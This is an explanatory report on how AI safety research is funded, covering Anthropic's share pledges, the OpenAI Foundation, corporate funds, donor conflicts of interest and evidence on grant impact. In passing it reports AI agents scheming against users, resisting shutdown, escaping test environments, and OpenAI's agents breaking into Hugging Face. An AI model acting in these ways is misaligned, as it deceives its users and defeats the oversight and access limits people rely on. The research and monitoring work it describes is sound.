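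Anthropic has said that the fund might make large donations to non-profits, pay money directly to particular groups of people, or help workers whom AI displaces. The fund may not use any of its shares to pay for lobbying or political donations. The only sum attached to its work so far is $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, which Anthropic promised before it announced the fund. Anthropic separately gave $50 million to the city of San Francisco from the company rather than the fund. AI safety research would fit the fund's broad purpose, but Anthropic hasn't said how much that research will get.

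Anthropic says that about 20 percent of its shares will go to public purposes, counting those from the founders, employees, match and fund. The published figures come to about $250 billion, or roughly a sixth of the company at its flotation value. The difference may come from pledges made after September or from the new shares Anthropic sold. Some shares may also be counted twice, since the founders are employees too.

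### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation gave very little until recently. It gave $2.6 million in 2023 and $7.5 million in 2024, mostly for AI research, and ended 2024 with about $14 million in assets, according to a Bloomberg report carried by the Bulgarian site Investor.bg. Its largest grant in 2024 was $1 million to a fund for AI safety research. It also gave hundreds of thousands of dollars for research at more than ten universities.

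After the restructuring of October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation held a 26 percent stake in OpenAI, worth about $130 billion at the time, and a warrant, which gives it the right to acquire more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI announced that the Foundation would devote $25 billion to health and to helping society cope with AI. That is nearly a fifth of what the stake was worth, and more than 3,000 times what the Foundation gave in 2024.

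The Foundation has granted only a small part of this. In June 2026 it planned to invest more than $1 billion over the following year. By late September it had announced seven commitments totalling $815 million and approved grant agreements worth over $750 million, according to Inside Philanthropy's figures in Manifund's bulletin. It had paid out nearly $200 million, which is less than 1 percent of the $25 billion but about 27 times the total for 2024.

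Most of the approved money is for other causes. The programme closest to AI safety is AI resilience, which OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs with a small team. The grants of more than $130 million that the Foundation was finalising in June fall under this programme, which has four parts: defence against biological threats, defence against cyberattacks, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. How the money is split between them is unknown, but an equal split would give model safety about $33 million.

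Manifund's estimate of $250 million for 2026 therefore looks high. The Foundation had paid out less than that across all its programmes by late September, so the figure is more plausible as a total for grants approved than for money paid out. The estimate also includes work on biological threats, which Coefficient excludes from its AI safety total.

### Money that companies give directly

Companies give much smaller sums directly to outside researchers, but the purpose of this money is usually clear. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, set up an AI Safety Fund of just over $10 million. The four companies and several philanthropists, including Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences, paid for it. The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, managed the fund at first and received the OpenAI charity's $1 million grant for it in 2024.

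Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects, chosen from over 100 proposals, that shared more than $5 million. Apollo Research received money to build monitors that could detect an AI agent scheming against its users. The fund has announced no new grantees in 2026 and seems to be winding down. Four of the world's richest technology companies thus gave a total of less than $10 million through their joint fund in about two years, though they may have spent far more on their own safety teams.

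The British government's Alignment Project has corporate backers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, but it doesn't say how much each contributed. Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and three other funders together offered up to $10 million for research on the safety of many AI agents acting together. Applications closed in August, and the funders had published no awards by November.

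Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI models, made the largest direct pledge. In October 2026 it promised computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Researchers often need computing power as much as cash, but they can't use it to pay salaries, and supplying it may cost Nvidia much less than the stated value. Mercor, a company that provides experts to AI developers, pledged $5 million in September for research on misalignment and related problems. Universities, non-profits and some small companies in the United States and Britain can apply for Mercor's money, but companies that sell AI training data can't.

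### What donors have pledged, committed and paid

| Source | Pledged | Committed | Paid | Reserved for AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | $112B at $83 a share | No figure | No figure | Nothing specified |
| Anthropic's employees | About $23B | No figure | No figure | Each employee decides |
| Anthropic's match | None beyond the shares reserved | About $53B, if employees give | No figure | Nothing specified |
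| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | Up to 2% more shares at each threshold | About $80B at $95 a share | No figure | Nothing specified |
| OpenAI Foundation | $25B | Over $750M | Nearly $200M | Part of $130M for AI resilience |
| Frontier Model Forum's fund | Over $10M, including philanthropists' money | Most of it | Most of it | All |
| Alignment Project | Over £27M from all backers | No company figures | No company figures | All |
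| Nvidia | $250M of computing power | No figure | No figure | All, including security |
| Mercor | $5M | No figure | No figure | All |

The money that companies and the OpenAI Foundation have clearly set aside for AI safety comes to less than half a billion dollars, even counting all of the AI resilience programme and every backer's share of the joint funds. More than half of this total is computing power from Nvidia. The total is about 0.2 percent of the value of the Anthropic shares promised to good causes. Anthropic's money could transform the field, but it has had little visible effect on AI safety funding so far.

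### The share of funding in 2026

The thirteen funders in Manifund's bulletin expect to give about $1.85 billion to AI safety in 2026. The share that comes from AI companies depends mainly on whether it includes grants from donors who have invested in AI companies but fund their grants with other wealth.

| What counts as AI company money | Amount in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI resilience grants the OpenAI Foundation described in June | $130M | 8% |
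| Manifund's estimate for the OpenAI Foundation instead | $250M | 13% |
| Also Nvidia and Mercor | $305M | 16% |
| Also Tallinn, Macroscopic and Schmidt | $469M | 25% |
| Also Moskovitz and Tuna | $1.5B | 79% |

The first row lowers the field's total to match the smaller figure for the OpenAI Foundation. Rows from the third onwards add Nvidia and Mercor to the total. They count a fifth of Nvidia's computing power towards 2026, although Nvidia pledged it only in October, and assume that Mercor gives its full contribution this year. The last two rows use everything the donors expect to give. No row includes the Alignment Project, because the companies' shares of its funding are unknown.

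It is hard to say whether Tallinn's $44 million counts as money from AI companies. He couldn't yet sell his Anthropic shares, and his DeepMind stake had been small, so his 2026 grants came mostly from other wealth. But with billions of dollars in shares, he could afford to give away more of his other money, so investing in Anthropic may have increased his giving before he sold any shares in the company.

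Macroscopic's funding is even harder to classify. It invested early in Anthropic, and its giving may more than triple in 2026. The increase could come from private sales of Anthropic shares or from other investments. Schmidt has ties to both Google and Anthropic.

Moskovitz and Tuna's roughly $1.03 billion accounts for most of the difference between 16 and 79 percent. Good Ventures already had enough money to pay for their 2026 grants, so there is little reason to think that money from Anthropic funded them. That could change if the unnamed non-profit that now holds their Anthropic stake sells its shares and gives the proceeds to AI safety. Facebook's parent company, Meta, now builds large AI models, so the value of any Meta shares the couple still own also depends partly on AI.

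The share of the money that came from AI companies is probably much closer to 16 percent than to 79 percent. The 79 percent figure is the share from people who have had a financial interest in frontier AI. It could be too low, because Manifund doesn't identify the donors behind Longview's $200 million. If all of them owned parts of AI companies, the figure would be 89 percent.

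## Have ties to AI companies changed what donors fund?

Critics of AI safety philanthropy say that it has come to depend on AI companies and serve their interests. If they are right, groups that want to stop AI development would struggle to get grants, most people whose training donors fund would go on to work for the companies, and researchers would avoid questions that the companies dislike. The source of donors' wealth can't settle the question, because someone who owns Anthropic shares may still pay for work that costs Anthropic money.

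### Groups that want to stop or restrict AI

Holly Elmore directs PauseAI US, which organises protests and lobbies for a worldwide pause in frontier AI development. She has accused Coefficient Giving of not funding her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests", according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* The dispute goes back to 2023, when Coefficient was called Open Philanthropy. Elmore says its staff gave her nonsensical reasons for refusing to look into a pause, either as a policy or a campaign.

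Open Philanthropy had a conflict of interest that year. Luke Muehlhauser, who made AI policy grants there, sat on Anthropic's board, and Moskovitz, who supplied most of the money, had invested in the company. A worldwide pause would have stopped Anthropic from training its next model. But Open Philanthropy also had older reasons to refuse. In 2015, six years before Anthropic existed, GiveWell thought it was too early to campaign for regulation, and Moskovitz disliked having to defend causes he wasn't convinced by.

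The refusal is therefore weak evidence of anyone's motive. One reader of Elmore's complaint pointed out that a funder who turns a group down may strongly oppose it or think it falls just short of the standard. Another thought that people simply disagreed about whether the public would support a pause and how much safety work is possible inside the companies. Elmore thinks the companies influence these judgements, and that most people in effective altruism dismiss a pause because they would lose their reputation with the industry and their access to it if they supported one. If she is right, a grant-maker could serve Anthropic's interests without thinking about its share price.

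The closest Coefficient has come to a public reply is a remark by its chief executive, Alexander Berger, about how people see the organisation in general: "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* quotes the remark, which first appeared in an article by Smith. Smith's article also calls Coefficient "a favorite of Anthropic executives".

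Cost can't explain Coefficient's decision, because PauseAI US has three staff and a budget of about $440,000 a year, less than 0.05 percent of what Coefficient expects to give to AI safety in 2026. The group's small size may have counted against it, though Elmore complains that effective altruists stayed away from her protests and then cited the low turnout to dismiss her strategy. The group narrowly missed a share of the prize money in a 2024 vote among effective altruists on where to donate, but it did very well, which suggests that small donors liked it more than the largest funder did.

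PauseAI US has found money elsewhere. Elmore names the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its funders, and one person gave it $90,000, according to Manifund's *PauseAI US*. She argues that having several funders makes her group healthier than charities that get all their money from Coefficient.

Other groups that want to stop or restrict AI also rely on Tallinn. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1.13 million for Palisade Research, which tests whether AI agents will hack computers or resist being shut down and uses the results to warn the public. That grant and the $1.61 million for MIRI, which now campaigns for an international halt, made up about 8 percent of the round. But $2.32 million of the combined amount was in matching pledges, so the groups had to raise money from other donors before receiving it. The fund's 2025 list, which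 covers most but not all of the grants, doesn't include PauseAI or ControlAI, a British group that campaigns against building superintelligence.

Tallinn also funds groups that watch the companies. The same round included $371,000 for AI Lab Watch, which rates companies on their safety practices, and $251,000 for OAISIS, which supports whistleblowers. He still owns Anthropic shares worth billions, whereas Moskovitz has given his away. A simple version of the absorption claim would predict that Tallinn is the less likely of the two to fund Anthropic's opponents. The opposite is true, although two donors are too few to establish a pattern.

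Open Philanthropy once funded MIRI generously too. It made its largest grant to MIRI, $7.7 million over two years, in 2020, before Anthropic existed. At the time, MIRI mostly did mathematical research and hadn't yet turned to campaigning. Either Anthropic's founding or MIRI's turn to campaigning could explain why Open Philanthropy's attitude later changed, so the timing alone isn't enough to blame Anthropic.

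A subtler criticism is that donors fund restrictions the companies can accept. According to Manifund, Tallinn's priorities include certification of data centres, speed limits on AI development, off-switches and committees with a veto. One critic told him that such schemes were too complicated to put much pressure on the companies, which could go along with the procedures and undermine them later. The critic thought veto committees would fail as the boards at DeepMind and OpenAI had, and suggested supporting residents who oppose new data centres. Tallinn answered that his list was more than a year old and badly needed an update, and he passed the criticism on to the people drafting one.

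The critic is right that a local campaign could have an effect sooner. But a working speed limit or off-switch would hurt Anthropic far more than losing one building site, so Tallinn's list doesn't look like a favour to the company. The list's weakness is that governments may never adopt its measures.

### Where funded people go to work

The best-known training programme in AI safety, ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), pairs new researchers with experienced mentors for several months. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $289,000 for it in 2025. Its fourth cohort, in the summer of 2023, had 60 trainees. In 2024 MATS surveyed people from its first four cohorts, and 46 percent replied. Of those who replied, 49 percent said they were working or interning on AI alignment or control, 29 percent said they were doing alignment research independently, and only 1.4 percent said they were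 working on making AI more capable.

These figures are less reassuring than they look because over half of the former trainees didn't answer. The true share working on alignment could be anywhere from 36 percent, if none of the people who didn't answer did, to 90 percent, if all of them did. People who had left the field probably had less reason to reply, so the true share is likely to be below the reported 78 percent.

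The survey also grouped people by the kind of work they did. Someone on Anthropic's alignment team and someone at a non-profit such as Redwood Research would give the same answer, so the figures don't show what share of trainees joined AI companies. Safety work is also hard to separate from capabilities work, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is alignment research but also makes the model easier to sell.

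Donors can defend sending trainees to the companies because the people who build a dangerous system are in the best position to make it safer. A safety researcher at Anthropic can test models before release, argue for a delay and tell outsiders if something goes wrong. An outside group may have better ideas but no way to make the company use them.

Critics see the same jobs as a subsidy to the companies. Suppose donors spend $50,000 each on training 100 people, and 40 of them join AI companies. The companies have then received $2 million of free training. They might have paid for it themselves; Anthropic, for example, has run its own paid fellowship since 2025. If a company would otherwise have hired someone just as careful, who would have done the same things in the job, the donors have saved it money without gaining any influence.

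The companies recruit where donors have gathered potential staff. Transformer found that nearly 30 Anthropic employees, including three recruiters, had registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's main AI laboratory combined. Some probably came because they belonged to the movement before they joined Anthropic, but the recruiters were presumably there to find staff.

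Pay may explain where trainees go better than donors' preferences do. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that its main difficulty in growing was finding excellent researchers, and that it had to compete for them with AI companies' soaring salaries. Barnes was appealing for money at the time, but her argument is plausible. If donors fund training but not good salaries outside the companies, they will end up training people for the companies. Coefficient's 2026 grants to Redwood and Epoch AI are large enough to help if the recipients spend much of the money on salaries.

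Some grant-makers have also moved to AI companies. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and led version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the pledge to pause. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Open Philanthropy, announced in 2025 that he was joining Anthropic to work on Claude's character. A critic objected to people in such a role accepting shares, because they could lose huge sums if they concluded that a model was unsafe.

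The OpenAI Foundation has also hired from other funders. Jacob Trefethen left Coefficient to lead the Foundation's work on AI for preventing disease, and Michael Belinsky, who had run Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme, joined in July 2026. Experienced grant-makers are scarce, so the Foundation has good reason to want them. But a grant-maker who might later want a job at a company, or at a foundation that owns part of one, has a reason to avoid offending it now, and no divestment policy removes that incentive.

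### From Epoch AI to Mechanize

In April 2025 three former Epoch AI researchers, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, announced Mechanize, a company that builds simulated workplaces where AI agents can practise office tasks. Its stated goal is to automate all work. Grants, chiefly from Open Philanthropy, had funded most of Epoch's research into how fast AI was advancing and what might slow it down. Some people in AI safety were angry that the three would now use what they had learned there to speed AI up.

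Epoch was already under suspicion because it had disclosed a few months earlier that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's test of advanced mathematics. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems for the test hadn't known about the funding. Epoch now says that most of its money comes from grants and donations, but that it also takes some from large AI companies such as Google. It admits that many of its projects may help to advance AI, but says its goal is to help society understand where the technology is heading, not to advance it.

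The affair supports part of the critics' case about careers, because donors helped pay for experience that three people then used to start a company the donors might never have funded. But it is weak evidence that company money corrupted the donors. The founders disagreed with many safety donors about how dangerous AI was and how much good automation would do, and they did not need help from Anthropic or OpenAI to reach those views.

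Donors could try to prevent a repeat by funding only researchers who share their fears, but this would make the research less trustworthy. Forecasters who must fear AI to keep their jobs have a reason to predict fast progress. Contracts wouldn't help much, because California, where Mechanize is based, doesn't enforce agreements that bar employees from joining or starting a competitor. Epoch also publishes most of its findings, so AI companies can use them even if all of its researchers stay. Coefficient evidently thinks the work is worth this risk, because it promised Epoch $68 million more than a year after Mechanize appeared.

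At least one investor in Mechanize also helps distribute AI safety money. Marcus Abramovitch, who leads Manifund's Falcon Fund, told TechCrunch in 2025 that he had invested in the company, and praised its founders for having thought more deeply about AI than anyone else he knew. Like Tallinn when he invested in Anthropic, Abramovitch cared about safety and backed people because he admired their careful thinking, even though they were building what other safety donors feared.

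### Which questions researchers study

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues examined how money and ideas circulate in the field. An epistemic culture is a community's way of producing knowledge and deciding what to believe. Ahmed and her colleagues argue that the field's careers advice and web forums, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions reinforce one another. A student might read about AI risk on a forum, get career advice from a charity, win an essay prize and then do research that the next student reads, within a community that shares the same assumptions.

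This is a good account of how a field could come to neglect some questions without anyone forbidding them. It doesn't show what the same people would have studied with other donors' money, because Ahmed and colleagues had no comparison group. They were also mostly interested in ideas from effective altruism and the study of human extinction. They describe members of the community spreading into technology companies, universities and policy organisations, so safety donors may influence the companies as well as be influenced by them.

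Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla studied company funding of academics in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021). They compared large technology companies with tobacco firms, which had paid for academic research to improve their image and cast doubt on the harm from smoking. They also checked the CVs of 135 academics who worked on AI at Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They could determine the funding of 83, and 48 of those (58 percent) had received money from large technology companies. Counting former jobs and internships, 32 of 33 who worked on AI ethics had some financial tie.

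The funding of the other 52 academics was unknown, so the share with company money could be anywhere from 36 to 74 percent. Even 36 percent is substantial, but an old internship is a much weaker tie than a current grant, and the Abdallas didn't test whether people with company funding reached different conclusions. They made a stronger case that companies could influence AI research than that companies had done so. Their study covered academics at four leading universities, so it doesn't show how Coefficient or Tallinn choose grants.

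A better test would be to compare what donors funded before and after they had a stake in a frontier company. The available evidence is mixed. GiveWell and FLI already favoured technical research in 2015, so the preference for making AI safer rather than stopping it predates Anthropic. But the companies' growth may have strengthened that preference. Karnofsky has argued for measures that help "companies do more and more risk-reducing things that don't slow them down". Someone who wants a pause could agree with all his technical priorities and still think he had left out the main question, which is whether AI development should continue for now.

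Coefficient's $36.6 million grant to Redwood Research in November 2025 shows why it is hard to classify research as friendly or hostile to the industry. Redwood studies AI control, or limiting the damage a model can do even if it is working against its users. A company can use control methods to justify deploying models it doesn't fully trust, which suits its business. But the same expertise allowed Redwood's chief scientist to spend six days at OpenAI with two METR researchers, investigating how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The investigation embarrassed OpenAI, and Coefficient, which funded Redwood's work, also supports making powerful AI safer instead of stopping it.

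### Reviewers who may need employees' donations

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy recommends that companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and says these reviewers should have no financial interest in Anthropic. Transformer reported that Karnofsky then pointed out a difficulty with this, writing that many Anthropic employees have friends in the AI safety community and "could be a major source of donations" for the non-profits that might do the reviewing.

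A non-profit that reviews AI companies can have a financial interest in them through its donors, even if it owns no shares. Suppose it has a budget of $10 million, of which $4 million comes from Anthropic employees. If it publishes a harsh review of Anthropic and half of these donors stop giving, it loses a fifth of its income. If the review also makes the share price fall by 20 percent, the remaining donors' shares are worth less. The non-profit's managers could see this risk without anyone at Anthropic threatening them. One online critic predicted that donors from the industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them" and would favour charities that suited their own interests.

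METR is the clearest test so far, because it has reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks from its models. In May 2026, it criticised a survey that Anthropic had cited as evidence in one of these reports (METR, 2026). METR thought the survey's sample was too small, its questions were too coarse and its results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating all of it.

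A reviewer that only wanted to please Anthropic wouldn't have published this. But METR gets no money from AI companies or their employees, so its independence doesn't show what a reviewer funded by them would do. METR also has enough money to be selective, having announced $71 million of new commitments over six months in 2026, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*.

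That article covered a September 2026 accusation by Kevin Bass, a Substack writer, that METR had a conflict of interest because of Moskovitz. According to Bass, Moskovitz's Anthropic stake helps fund Good Ventures and Coefficient, which in turn support METR. Protos did not check whether this was true. The claim that the two organisations support METR looks doubtful, since METR doesn't name either in its long list of supporters, though the list isn't complete.

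Bass could have made a better case with other donors. METR lists Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its donors, and their respective backers, Eric Schmidt and Tallinn, both invested in Anthropic in 2021. But the fund recommended only $548,000 for METR in 2025, less than 1 percent of the funding commitments METR announced the following year, and Tallinn would have paid most of that only as others gave. METR seems unlikely to risk its reputation for such a sum. The personal ties are closer than the financial ones, since Ajeya Cotra, who used to work at Open Philanthropy, is on METR's staff and on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme.

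Journalists who cover these conflicts can have the same problem. Transformer printed Elmore's accusation against Coefficient, its main funder, and disclosed the connection. Transformer's publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, says that donors have no control over its reporting. That one article supports the claim, but readers can't see which articles a publication decided not to write.

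TNW raises a different worry, that a fall in AI companies' share prices would shrink the budget for checking them just when checking was most needed. Whether the need would be greater depends on why the shares fall. If AI has turned out to be less capable than investors hoped, there is less danger to check and the loss matters less, which is the reasoning behind mission hedging. But if the shares fall because a model has caused a serious accident, reviewers will have less money and much more to do. A reviewer could prepare by keeping enough cash or government bonds to cover a year or two of costs.

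Tallinn is trying to find inspectors who don't depend on donations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections in which AI companies check one another under independent supervision. The companies would look for security problems before a model's release, such as ways for it to escape from a test environment. Tallinn will contribute at least $5 million, and up to $5 million more if other funders give twice that additional amount. Rivals have strong reasons to find faults, and they know what to look for. But they may also want to protect the industry's reputation, or be lenient with a competitor that will inspect them next.

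### Rules meant to keep money independent

In October 2026 Coefficient announced that it and Good Ventures would by default give the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for bed nets, their shares in the for-profit AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. Coefficient wants to be able to fund AI policy without owning assets whose value the policy might affect. Manifund notes that, according to the malaria charity, Coefficient expects to have invested hundreds of millions of dollars in such companies by the end of 2027.

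The rule removes the most obvious conflict, but Coefficient still has some interest in the companies' success because it already funds global health. If it wants the malaria charity to have $100 million and the donated shares are worth $60 million, it has to provide only $40 million more and can spend the rest elsewhere. If the shares are worthless, it has to provide the full amount. This interest would disappear only if Coefficient ignored the shares when deciding how much else to give to global health. The words "by default" also leave room for exceptions, and staff who chose an investment may want it to succeed for the sake of their reputations.

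The new rule doesn't settle what happens to Moskovitz and Tuna's older stake in Anthropic. According to KSL, they have moved it to a non-profit whose name is undisclosed. Moskovitz says the shares are "entirely in our foundation", while Berger says they did not go to Coefficient itself.

Protos reports that Forbes put the donated stake at no more than 0.8 percent of Anthropic. At the flotation price, a stake of that size would be worth about $12 billion, more than the $10.1 billion of total assets in Good Ventures' latest tax filing. The couple can't spend that money on themselves, but they would have far more to give away if Anthropic did well. A donor who cares deeply about giving may want that almost as much as personal wealth. Publishing the non-profit's name, who controls it and when it plans to sell would let others judge how much the stake matters.

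Astralis goes further by refusing money from major AI companies and their employees, as well as from governments and from political parties active in AI policy. It can therefore fund a company's critics without worrying about losing that company's donations. But the rule, as Manifund describes it, doesn't mention investors, so someone who owned many Anthropic shares but had never worked there could apparently donate. Astralis has many donors, which limits what any one of them could demand, but outsiders can't check their holdings.

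METR has made its rules stricter over time. Barnes earlier said that it would take donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* says it now accepts no donations made by or at the direction of employees of frontier companies. The old limit would have let a reviewer get 49 percent of its income from a company's staff, and losing that much would close most organisations.

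Under the stricter rule, Anthropic employees' money could still reach METR through the pooled funds that support it, including Longview's. This is much less dangerous than a direct gift, because the fund's managers choose where the money goes and an employee can't withdraw support from METR alone. But if employees supplied most of a fund's money, its managers might hesitate to back a reviewer that their donors disliked.

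METR refuses payment from AI companies for its risk assessments, but it accepts a large amount of free use of their models, which it would otherwise have to buy. In September 2026 Anthropic also agreed to give METR access to employees and internal transcripts for eight weeks. A reviewer needs such access to find anything important, and the company can decline to renew it. Donors can pay for the model use, but only the company or a law can give an outsider the right to read the company's internal records.

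PauseAI, an international organisation separate from Elmore's group, relies on disclosure. It asks donors of more than £10,000 whether they have major financial interests in AI, excluding broad holdings such as index funds. It still expects to accept most of these donations. Its main concern is that a donor with such interests might push it to campaign against Anthropic but not OpenAI, or the reverse. Although PauseAI wants to stop every frontier company, campaigning against only some of them could help the others.

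## What evidence is there that the grants work?

The field of AI safety has grown quickly, and companies and governments use some of the research that donors paid for. It is much harder to tell how much of this would have happened without the grants, and nobody has shown that the grants made a catastrophe less likely.

### How many people work in the field

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 1,100 people worked on AI safety in September 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 of them did technical research, and the rest did non-technical work such as policy and campaigning. McAleese found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then used their websites to estimate the number of full-time-equivalent staff.

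Readers quickly found both undercounts and overcounts. The count listed 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, where one researcher put the technical staff at about 18. It listed 25 at a Cambridge centre where an employee thought perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant. It also missed many Chinese groups, and academics who study safety outside safety organisations.

Part of the growth may come from better counting. The non-technical figure rose from 100 to 500 in three years, but it would have only slightly more than doubled at the growth rate of about 30 percent a year in McAleese's trend line. Roughly 290 of the 500 worked at organisations that already existed in 2022. Those organisations have hired since, but the earlier estimate probably left out many people who already worked there.

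Donors didn't pay for all of the real growth, either. About 245 of the 1,100 people worked for AI companies or for public bodies in Britain, the United States and the European Union. Coefficient's AI safety giving rose almost fivefold between 2022 and 2025, faster than the number of people. Some of that money will pay for work in later years, so this doesn't mean that each researcher has become more expensive. A headcount also doesn't measure whether people's work is useful.

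### Research that companies and governments use

In 2024 Open Philanthropy spent roughly $25 million on better tests of what AI agents can do. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) reported that the American and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using some of these tests to measure whether AI could help with cyberattacks or with creating a pandemic. The results can be very important because a company may promise to add stronger safeguards once a model passes a certain threshold. In February 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both said their models were approaching such a threshold for help with biological weapons.

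Berger doesn't say which test a company used on which model, or whether the result changed a decision. Without those details, the money can't be traced further. The companies would have needed some tests even without the grants, so donors can claim credit only for the difference between the funded tests and whatever the companies would have used instead.

Arcadia Impact, another grantee, brought together software engineers who design tests for Britain's AI Security Institute and build software that lets outsiders contribute more. This is a better case for a follow-up study than most, though a small one, because the institute is clearly the user and could say whether it would otherwise have hired such engineers itself.

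It is less clear which donors helped bring about "if-then" safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which tie safeguards to a model's abilities. Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, credit METR, several AI companies, a British government department and a think tank with developing them. But they say only that Open Philanthropy funded "some but not all" of the policy work they praise, and METR doesn't name Open Philanthropy as a donor. The companies did adopt the idea, but that may not last, since in 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

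Grantees' own claims are often even vaguer. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, FAR.AI claims that its research has influenced safety practices at major AI laboratories, but doesn't name the practices or the laboratories. It hopes for three to five "major technical breakthroughs" by 2028. Its funders could check whether it achieved them if they agreed now on what would count as a breakthrough.

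Even research that officials read may not improve their decisions. Open Philanthropy funded the groups behind two papers on AI and biological weapons, according to Berger and Oehlsen. One found that language models could help people with little laboratory training develop new pathogens, while the other, from RAND, found that current models didn't substantially raise the risk of an attack. Funding both is a good way to learn the truth, but a donor who counts government citations would score either paper as a success even if it was wrong.

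### What a training grant buys

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, has tried to compare training programmes by how much useful research they produce. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* measures this in "quality-adjusted research years". One unit is a year of full-time work done now by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to AI safety as adversarial robustness, which means making AI systems hard to fool with deliberately misleading inputs. For each participant, the number of units is

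role × ability × the total over 60 years of (hours × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI)

The benefit of a programme is the total with it minus the total without it. The weight for role is 1 for a scientist, 10 for a professor, and 0.1 for an engineer or doctoral student.

Suppose a programme spends $200,000 on ten students. Each has a 2 percent chance of becoming a scientist, and those who do would work on adversarial robustness for 58 years. Without the programme, they would all have chosen topics of no use to AI safety. Ignoring the adjustments for time, each student adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 units, so the programme adds 11.6 units, or 58 per million dollars.

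CAIS then put in its estimates for three real programmes and a typical student group, and compared them with simply paying an exceptional researcher.

| Programme | Cost | Units per $1M before adjusting for time | Units per $1M after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, ten days for secondary-school students | $9M | 340 | 4.7 |
| CAIS's former summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 1,000 | 19 |
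| Student group at a leading university | $350,000 | 2,800 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 18,000 | 340 |
| Exceptional scientist for one year | $500,000 | No figure | 170 |
| Exceptional doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | No figure | 35 |

The adjustments for time include changes in productivity and the chance that people leave AI, but discounting matters most. CAIS assumed that research a year from now is worth 20 percent less than research today, because early work can influence a small field more. At that rate, a year of research eight years from now is worth about 17 percent as much as a year of research today. The adjustments cut the figures by a factor of 20 to 70, but they hardly change which student programmes look best, because most of the students would start their careers at about the same time.

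The result depends most on how relevant the research topic is. CAIS says that two plausible views about which topics matter could change a programme's estimated impact a thousandfold. If the ten students in the example worked on something ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, their programme would produce 580 units per million dollars, but it would produce none if the topic turned out to be useless. A donor therefore has to decide which research is valuable before using the model to judge training, and experts disagree most on that question.

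The other inputs are rough too. CAIS drew on surveys of people who run such programmes and on its own staff, and it admits that most assumptions followed "a short moment of thought". The Atlas organisers were too busy to comment on the assumptions about their programme. But CAIS gave its own summer course a poor score, which suggests that it wasn't just advertising its own work.

CAIS also applied the method to events for working researchers. It estimated that a $5,200 social evening at a machine-learning conference produces 29,000 units per million dollars, about 170 times the figure for the exceptional scientist. Almost all of the estimated benefit comes from a very slight shift in what the guests study afterwards, which CAIS assumed and did not measure. The model is more useful for finding out which assumptions matter than for deciding which of the two to fund.

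### Looking back at old grants

Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, looked up the outcomes of 23 grants that the Long-Term Future Fund had made at least two years earlier. He left out five others because of possible conflicts of interest.

| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
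| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| **Total** | **23** | **$803,650** |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48 percent, did at least as well as expected, and they received 41 percent of the money. If all six grants with unknown outcomes had gone well, the share of grants would be 74 percent. Sempere's own figure for the success rate was 30 to 40 percent. He found this disappointing at first but thought it might be about right for a fund that deliberately takes risks.

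He relied mainly on short web searches. When he followed up some of the grants that seemed to have produced nothing, he found work that was unpublished or hard to find. His categories also depend on what he expected, so a fund could score well by making grants with modest aims. He kept most individual assessments private, partly to spare people who had taken a reasonable risk and failed.

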